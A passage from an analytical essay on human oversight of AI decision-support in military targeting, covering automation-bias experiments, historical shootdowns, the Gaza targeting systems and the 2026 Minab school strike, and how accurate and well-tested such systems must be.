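Many of those matches would have happened anyway. People without guidance get about 13 in 40 such faces wrong, so the bad guidance swayed only about four or five answers. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which people would also show to a human staff officer.

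In other settings, people are more suspicious of AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), 57 computer science students disagreed more with recommendations about cyber threats when they were labeled as coming from an AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. The reasons people write down may not be their actual reasons. Still, the subject of the advice probably matters, because people seem more willing to believe that a computer can classify an image than that it can make moral judgments about people's lives.

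### Rare errors and a good record

Reviewers get little reward for checking accurate software because they rarely find an error. If a check takes five minutes and always catches a mistake, a reviewer will find one error per 100 minutes of checking, on average, when 5% of recommendations are wrong. Finding one takes 250 minutes at a 2% error rate and more than 83 hours at 0.1%. A reviewer who approves everything at a 2% error rate will be right 98% of the time, and will look as competent as a careful colleague until something goes wrong. The careful colleague also gets little practice at recognising errors.

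A good record also increases trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they behave later.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

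| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right or wrong | |
|---|---|---|
| | Right | Wrong |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of these mammograms wrong. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from the experiment how much those suggestions contributed to the readers' mistakes. The machine's 30% error rate is also far higher than any army should accept in a fielded system, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people handle errors that occur once a month.

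### Too little time, and too little sleep

A short deadline rules out some checks. If phoning the repair yard takes five minutes and the lieutenant has 72 seconds, even a careful lieutenant can't finish the call, and the tug stays off the list.

Time pressure also increased reliance on AI advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, and this may have made the consequences of wrong advice more severe. But time pressure reduced participants' overall performance less when they had the AI than when they worked alone. An aid can therefore be worth having under time pressure on average, even if its errors are most dangerous then.

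Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied the missed alerts that the West Point experiment left out. They had 204 students monitor simulated air traffic for aircraft on course to pass too close. The automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed six, which the students had to find and resolve. Every few minutes the students rated their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. When fatigue was one point above average, they fell by a factor of 1.4.

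An earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it is a problem for commanders, because people tend to be busiest and most tired in crises, when they most need to catch errors.

Tired people may also be poor judges of their own mistakes. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), an experiment on detecting undersea threats, participants grew more confident in their false alarms as they tired. Software that pointed out possible targets didn't improve their performance when they were alert, but their detection held up when they used it while tired. A rule that operators should ask for help when they feel unsure would therefore miss some cases in which a tired operator needs it.

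### When agreeing is easier than checking

Many screens let an operator accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI when correcting them took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions.

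Checking every AI output can also fail. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to review an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

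A staff that can't check every recommendation could review more of the errors by focusing on conditions where the classifier is known to be weak. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the staff has time to check 200, a random sample would include about 10 of the errors. If 200 of the recommendations involve boats seen in rain, and 30 of the errors are among them, checking only those cases would cover 30. The staff can do this only if somebody has told them that the classifier is weak in rain, and they would still miss any fault that nobody has discovered yet.

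Checking a recommendation in a headquarters is hard partly for social reasons. A lieutenant who questions the destroyer plan is asking a commander to wait, and will usually have delayed a sound plan.

### Checks that rely on the machine's own data

Suppose the lieutenant does wonder about the tug and opens the database, which lists it as under repair. This is the same wrong entry that the software used, so checking the database more carefully won't help. The lieutenant can catch the error only with information that doesn't depend on the entry, such as from a phone call to the yard or an officer who saw the tug sail.

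Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their main analysis for a similar reason. In those rounds, one of the aircraft's three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't tell by looking whether the advice was right. An armed force can create the same problem by accident if its software shows the operator a label and a small cropped image but not the wider scene or the original radar plots.

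The machine can also influence a check by directing attention. Fingerprint examiners use software that searches a database and ranks the most likely matches. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the list before examiners saw it. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print was at the top. According to Pearson and colleagues, examiners also wrongly accept more prints near the top of such lists and wrongly reject more further down. The ranking affected how examiners used the evidence, even though they could see the prints themselves.

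An officer might likewise examine the destroyer plan closely and skim the helicopter plan, simply because the destroyer is at the top.

### Losing the skill to notice

Besides losing practice, people who rely on a machine may learn its mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), some participants classified images with help from an AI that made a systematic error. They kept making the same error after the researchers removed the AI. In one experiment, the errors didn't decline when participants began working alone, and they spread to ambiguous images. This suggests that the participants had learned a false rule and weren't just slow to adjust to working alone.

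An officer who has absorbed the machine's false rule will tend to miss exactly the errors that the machine makes. That makes it worse for a reviewer than simply being out of practice, which may lead to missed errors of every kind. The experiments were short, so they can't show what happens to a staff that reviews machine-made plans for years.

People also cannot be relied on to notice when they learn less with AI help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes recent research in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding, even though they learned the least.

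### Describing the situation or recommending an action

Two simulation studies suggest that people catch more of a machine's errors when it only describes a situation and leaves them to choose the action. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury ran an air-defence task in which an aid gave some participants an aircraft's status and others a recommendation. Imperfect advice did more harm as a recommendation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with a targeting task. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only supplied information.

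A likely reason is that people who receive only the facts have to work out what to do, and may find a contradiction while doing so. People who receive a recommendation can skip that work.

A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less workload while it worked properly, but they performed worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise this result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many more errors to expect.

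Most of the participants in those experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and found none. Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the software meant to help the operators kept working. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect, and the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern.

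The objection about the valve is strong, since a reviewer's problem is software that gives bad advice, not a breakdown somewhere else. But it only removes evidence against the effect, without adding any support for it. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect holds for experts doing complex work, which describes most military staffs.

In a more recent air-traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, half the students had software that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and half had software that resolved conflicts itself. The second group took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts that the automation missed, but didn't miss significantly more of them. A 12-second delay would hardly matter with an armed boat three hours away, but it would use up 15% of the time with a missile 80 seconds away. But the students with the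 simpler software raised more false alarms.

### Explanations, first judgments and second reviewers

Explanations can help people catch a bad recommendation, but they can also make things worse. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and others in which they reduced it by making the answer easier to check than to work out alone. By that measure, a one-line note on the age of the tug's record is a better explanation than three fluent paragraphs in favour of the destroyer, which would take much longer to check. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

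Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. This reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, including one on planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they receive life-or-death advice, or showing the advice only on request.

Participants in the robot study, though, did answer before hearing from the robot, and they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. The West Point participants also answered first. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much answering first helped. But a first answer offers little protection if the person has no good grounds for it. Letting the staff plan first may help more, because they then have their own plan to compare with the machine's list.

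A second reviewer can help if the two reviewers miss different things. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, and only 8 of the 50 errors in the first example get through instead of 20. But if the 20 errors that the first reviewer misses all come from a database that both consult, the second reviewer will miss them too. Real cases will usually fall between these two. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that someone else will check.

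Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose giving reviewers different jobs. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many outputs, and a third checks that the organisation follows its rules. The paper presents a framework, not an experiment, so it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. But the division makes sense for faults that a single case can't reveal. A lieutenant who sees one boat wrongly labelled as armed can't tell that the classifier makes this mistake whenever it rains, but an analyst with a month of labels and a record of what the boats turned out to be probably could.

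The analyst's discovery would come too late for the first fishing boat. It would help with later ones only if the analyst could get the software changed or warn the lieutenants. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

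## What do failures in real operations show?

Failures in war are harder to study than errors in experiments, where researchers plant the wrong recommendations themselves. Investigators have to reconstruct what was on the screen, and the armed force that fired usually holds the recordings. Official inquiries published findings on two older air-defence cases, the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot missile batteries in 2003. For Israel's targeting software in Gaza, the main sources are anonymous officers. Most details of the American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 come from leaks, because the Pentagon has not released its report.

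### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the Aegis recordings with data from a nearby frigate, the Sides. Both showed the aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor. It was transmitting a civilian identification code.

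The crew came to believe otherwise. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and one operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings contain no such code from the airliner. According to the inquiry, the operator had left the identification equipment set to the airport's range for about 90 seconds and may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator also looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it; the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Other crew members then reported that the contact was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. But one officer called out that it could be a commercial aircraft.

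The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide after first hearing of a possible threat, while still dealing with the gunboats. He ordered the ship to fire, and two missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The inquiry thought that "stress, task-fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Crew members who had decided they were facing a fighter passed on what fitted that belief. The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Somebody had to read it off a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

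It is still unclear why anyone reported a descent. Some later analyses point to the way Aegis numbered its contacts. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. If they are right, someone may have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude, and the design deserves more of the blame than the inquiry gave it. The captain's judgement is also disputed. The inquiry considered his decision reasonable given what the crew had reported, but David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, wrote in 1989 that the crew of the Vincennes had wanted a chance to show what Aegis could do.

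### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a US battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

In both cases the machine misidentified the aircraft. It classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Board of Inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile.

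The battery crew that fired on the Tornado had little other information. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The Board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without the aircrew noticing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew lacked the wider air picture that a headquarters could have supplied.

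The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired on the Tornado in what they took to be self-defence. The Board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It is harder to say that anyone decided to fire on the F/A-18. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes an order to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode, which was enough to make them fire. Patriot was working as an autonomous weapon in that mode, so the case is useful here mainly as a comparison.

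The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and its operators as "trained to trust the system's software". The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But Iraq launched few missiles. Patriot engaged nine, while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the air was friendly. With about 60 batteries operating, the board wrote, even very unlikely failures could be expected to kill someone.

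How much blame those who shot down the Tornado deserve is a matter of judgement. They followed their rules and tried to check the classification. The British Board could not be certain about the transponder either, because it based its conclusion on the absence of replies and on tests of similar equipment.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb and another called Lavender to help find people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described both systems in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. His April 2024 article on Lavender was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

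According to those officers, Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the military's general staff, said before the war that the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in 2021, while intelligence staff had once produced about 50 a year.

The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. By their account, the military knew this error rate when it approved the system for wider use. If 10% held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would not have been militants.

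Human officers still approved the targets. One officer told Abraham that they spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and that they added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It has said that the aim with the Gospel is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. That is an odd aim, because a complete match could mean either that the machine is always right or that the analysts always agree with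 it.

Later accounts suggest that both versions are too simple. *The Guardian* reported on an early 2023 talk in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described using machine learning to find Hamas members from the traits of known ones, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. But Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for the *Washington Post* also casts doubt on 20 seconds as the normal standard. It described a rule that analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military reduced this to one at the start of the war, and one soldier said that an understaffed unit had sometimes attacked with none. So the depth of review seems to have varied between units and over time.

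No outside inquiry has had the logs, so it is harder to establish what went wrong than it was in the air-defence cases. Some of the deaths also had little to do with software errors. Abraham's sources said that officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. People set that limit, and it would have been the same even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate.

### The school in Minab, 2026

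On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike is the most relevant case for decision support because American forces were using the Maven Smart System, the AI platform for building a situational picture and planning strikes, on a larger scale than ever before.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156 and the UN investigators' figure of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. American reports from March fell in between, with "over 165" from the television station KTNV and at least 175 from *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026). The UN figure is probably the best, because it came months later and from people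 outside both governments.

#### An old record and a lost note

The system involved in the Minab school strike was primarily a database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and a Revolutionary Guard base share one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. American records still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) cited in March.

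An analyst had flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

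It isn't clear how old the reviewers' imagery was. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence was there by 2016, so if that report is right, the imagery should have shown the school's separate entrance, and part of the failure was in reading the imagery. Other sources say that some targets rested on intelligence a decade old. If this was one of them, the imagery may not have shown the fence or the entrance. More recent pictures existed, including one from December 2025 that showed people playing in the schoolyard.

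#### The warnings

At Minab, the software apparently did give a warning much like the note suggested for the tug's record. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of a CNN report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that both MIDB and MARS flagged that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of CNN's sources attribute this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

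According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated the most urgent targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and directly threatened American forces. That order makes sense for protecting troops, but it left fixed sites until last. Since the base could not move and had been on a list for over a decade, commanders could have left it off the first day's list and checked it later with little military disadvantage, unless something there was urgent.

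A warning attached to all of a country's targets is also weak, because it doesn't help anyone tell the school from hundreds of old records that were still correct. An officer who has clicked through it many times has little reason to expect the next one to matter. This doesn't excuse the commanders, because the check requested in the warning would have found the school.

There were other chances to catch the mistake. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials describe how a "deliberate" target, one chosen well in advance, is normally reviewed. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. A reviewer who sees something odd can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked. An optional step called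 target vetting checks the underlying intelligence, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not discussed this target with the Israeli military beforehand, so Israel provided no extra check either.

#### How fast the targeting was

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's pace works out to one target every 86 seconds. That pace is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staff had chosen many of them months or years earlier.

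The pace seems to have left too little time to update the records. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent image and search for it online. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, or about six analysts working for two weeks. Checking 13,000 in the same two weeks would take about 80 analysts. The half hour is an invented figure, and a difficult site could take days. Even so, it looks as though the largest military in the world could have done this if its leaders had started early enough or accepted a shorter list.

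Finding people to do it might have been harder. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that such jobs were hard to fill even in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

#### Was it Maven?

Many people blamed AI within days, and over 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about its use. Albergotti's sources blame people. They say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the base would have come from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. The public evidence on Maven's part is thin:

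| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| American forces used Maven in the opening strikes | Consistent reporting; Central Command's chief also confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" in March |
| Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | The Decoder, citing earlier reports; Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents |
| The strike used an outdated record | Anonymous officials, in several outlets |
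| Maven recommended or ranked the school as a target | Inference from the claims above |
| An AI would probably have avoided the mistake | Albergotti, from interviews with former officials and others |

O'Connor mentions media reports that attributed the strike partly to "over-reliance on AI", but the detailed accounts describe databases, analysts and commanders, and none identifies a Maven recommendation that someone should have rejected. An older case, which involved no AI, also supports the sources who blame people. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because target databases still listed it at its former address.

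The claim that AI would have done better is plausible but untested. Software can detect new walls by comparing satellite images, and a search of Iranian business listings found the school. But American forces had such software on 28 February, and the school was still hit. The tools could help only if someone connected them to the target list and set them to look for schools. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

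AI may have contributed less directly. A platform that can turn a target list into strike plans in minutes lets a military attack 1,000 places in a day, including some that planners with paper maps might not have reached for weeks, during which someone might have updated the record. This is speculation about Minab, but it fits Lewis's broader view that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

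#### An unpublished inquiry

Cohen reports that the Pentagon finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and that they indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

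That general submitted a first report in April. Central Command has kept it since, and the official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. According to Cohen's sources, the command also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, even though officers still planning strikes could have learned from them. In May its chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July that there might never be a conclusive report. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

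A UN fact-finding mission did publish its findings. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission also rejected the theory that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. This is compatible with the leaks, since the coordinates were for that building and the people who approved them apparently thought it was still military. The two sides differ on how blameworthy that belief was. The best evidence on that question is presumably in the unpublished report, which would show who saw the warnings and what they did next.

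### Which cases show overreliance?

The Patriot shootdowns are the clearest examples. The software misclassified two aircraft, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The term "automation bias" fits that training better than it fits the crew who shot down the Tornado, because they had a minute to decide and no second air picture to compare. Gaza would be a far larger example if Abraham's sources described normal practice. The evidence that they did is credible, but it comes from a few people whose accounts outsiders can't check against records.

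On the Vincennes, people's incorrect reports replaced correct data from the ship's Aegis system. This resembles algorithm aversion, except that the crew believed they were reporting what Aegis showed, and nobody aboard had decided that it was unreliable.

The failure at Minab was a bad database record that neither people nor software corrected. The analyst who noticed the change couldn't update the record from the tool at hand, and the reviewers who could have updated it didn't. As far as anyone has shown, people relied too much on that record, not on an AI's recommendation. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, commanders also disregarded a correct machine output, which makes Minab more like the Vincennes than most commentary on AI suggests.

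Telling operators to trust the machine less would therefore be a poor general rule. It might have saved the Tornado's crew, but on the Vincennes it could have made matters worse. At Minab, as with the tug, checking the official database would only have returned the same wrong entry, so a reviewer needed the 2019 note or a recent photograph. Some targeting experts now want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A mismatch would give the reviewer a specific reason to stop and look at one building, which a general warning about old data would not.

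## How accurate must a machine's recommendations be?

Any software that looks for something rare, such as an armed boat or an outdated target record, will also flag things its users aren't looking for. Vendors and officials often describe its performance with one number, such as 95% accuracy. Even when that number is correct, it may give a commander little basis for deciding whether to believe a flag.

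### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 vessels, of which 100 are armed boats. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95 of the armed boats. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it also flags 495 of the other 9,900 vessels. The lieutenant gets 590 flags, and only 95, or 16%, are correct.

The classifier is also 95% accurate overall, because it labels 9,500 of the 10,000 vessels correctly. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, but it would miss every vessel it was meant to find.

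The share of flags that are right is

p = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of vessels that are armed, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. Here π is 1%. If half the vessels were armed, the same classifier's flags would be right 95% of the time. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of armed boats and fishing boats could therefore honestly report that 95% of its flags were correct, and a navy could then take it to a fishing ground where only 16% are.

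When armed boats are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than detecting every armed boat would. Detecting every one would raise that share to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

Ranked plans are harder to score than labels because a plan can be workable without being the best available. A viability figure like those from the Air Force's DASH experiments wouldn't count the missing tug as an error.

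### How sure should a commander be?

The answer depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let p be the probability that the boat is armed, C₁ the cost of acting when it isn't, and C₂ the cost of holding back when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and holding back has an expected cost of pC₂. Acting is better when

(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂, or p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

If acting wrongly is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold for acting is 19/20, or 95%. A commander who mistook the classifier's 95% accuracy for the probability that a flagged boat is armed would think that probability just met the threshold, when it is actually 16%.

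A flag far too unreliable to justify an attack can still justify a closer look. If a flagged vessel has a 16% chance of being an armed boat, acting makes sense when wrongly holding back would do more than about 5.2 times as much harm as wrongly acting. That is plausible when acting means sending a helicopter to take photographs. Further checks also make the flags more reliable. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates examined the 590 flagged vessels, 78% of those it flagged again would be armed boats. A third would raise this to 99%, although the three sensors together would have missed 14 of the 100 armed boats.

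The formula suits decisions about where to send ships, but it is a poor guide to attacks because anyone can lower the threshold by giving enough weight to the harm from holding back. If a navy decided that losing the frigate would be 100 times as bad as killing a fishing crew, a boat with a 1% chance of being armed would meet the formula's threshold for attack.

The law of armed conflict doesn't allow this, because civilians are not lawful targets, however valuable the frigate is. The law's test for excessive civilian harm applies only to attacks on lawful targets. Additional Protocol I also requires planners to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, although the United Kingdom declared on ratifying it that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops.

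There is also a moral objection. The fishermen bear C₁ and the frigate's crew bear C₂, but the person who sets both values works for the frigate's side.

The trade-off exists even if nobody writes down how bad each error is. When software lists a boat as a target above a certain confidence score, that cut-off implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful attack and the harm of a missed one. If the scores are calibrated, a cut-off of 90% treats a wrongful attack as nine times as bad as a missed one. The formula is probably most useful for working out the ratio a cut-off implies, and for demanding more certainty than the law requires, never less.

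### Four standards for approving a system

An armed force also has to decide whether the software is good enough to use at all. It could apply any of four standards, and the same system can meet some and fail others. Suppose a navy staff working alone acts on 50 bad plans in every 1,000, the software alone would produce 30, and the staff and software together act on 35. The software passes if it only has to produce fewer bad plans than the staff acts on alone, and also if it only has to reduce the number the staff acts on. It fails if the navy requires every inexpensive fix to be made first, because showing the age of each database record would cut the 35 to 25. It also fails if the navy sets a fixed limit of 10.

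| Standard | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a trained human | Software alone with staff alone | Passes, 30 against 50 |
| Below a fixed error limit | Bad plans with the limit | Fails, whether one counts 30 or 35 |
| As safe as reasonably achievable | The system with what a reasonable effort could make it | Fails until the screen shows the age of records |
| The whole man-machine system improves | Staff using the software with staff alone | Passes, 35 against 50 |

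Comparing the machine with a trained human is appealing because the alternative to software is usually a person who also makes mistakes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) says that when AI takes over a human task such as route planning, its developers may argue that the risk of failure is no greater than when people did the work.

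The main problem with this comparison is that it ignores volume. A staff that selects 50 targets with a 10% error rate makes five mistakes. If software with a 2% error rate lets the staff select 1,000 targets, 20 will be wrong, four times as many. An armed force can address this by comparing total errors as well as error rates. It would also need a fair human baseline. The DASH-3 crews did not provide one, because they were working outside their normal training.

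A fixed limit doesn't loosen when the human baseline is poor, but it can keep out software that would save lives. In the example, it leaves the navy acting on 50 bad plans instead of 35. A defender of the limit could reply that the staff's procedure breaches it too, and that the navy should fix that first. That is reasonable in peacetime, but a navy at war may not have time. Fixed limits seem most useful for a few very serious errors, such as listing a hospital as a target, which an armed force shouldn't accept even if the average error rate improves.

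British safety law has long required risk to be reduced as far as is "reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The American counterpart, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), tells programmes to eliminate hazards if they can and otherwise to reduce the risk "to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". That wording gives deadlines more weight than the British test does.

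Requiring developers to make a system as safe as they reasonably can would lead to easy fixes that the other standards don't require, such as displaying the age of the tug's record even when the software already outperforms the staff. But this standard sets no limit on acceptable risk. If a bad classifier is the best anyone can build before a war starts, its developers can argue that it meets the standard. British regulators avoid this problem by treating some risks as intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them, so in practice the standard needs a similar limit alongside it.

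Judging the human and machine as one system comes closest to measuring what matters to the fishermen, because a recommendation to attack can kill them only if nobody rejects it. This approach also counts the errors that reviewers miss when better software makes them careless. JSP 936 is compatible with it, since it accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable.

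Test results depend on the crew. A fresh crew that knows it is being watched will check more carefully than a tired one that has just seen 500 correct recommendations, so a test result can be out of date within months. Regular tests with planted errors during ordinary shifts would help. Agreeing on what counts as an improvement is harder. Someone who mainly wants faster targeting could call a system better even if more bad plans got through, so the armed force has to decide before the test which errors it won't accept in return for speed.

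The best main test still seems to be how well people and the software perform together, combined with limits on the gravest errors and a duty to fix problems when doing so is easy. Outperforming a person working alone is a weak reason to approve the software, because people will be working with it.

### Should machine errors count for more?

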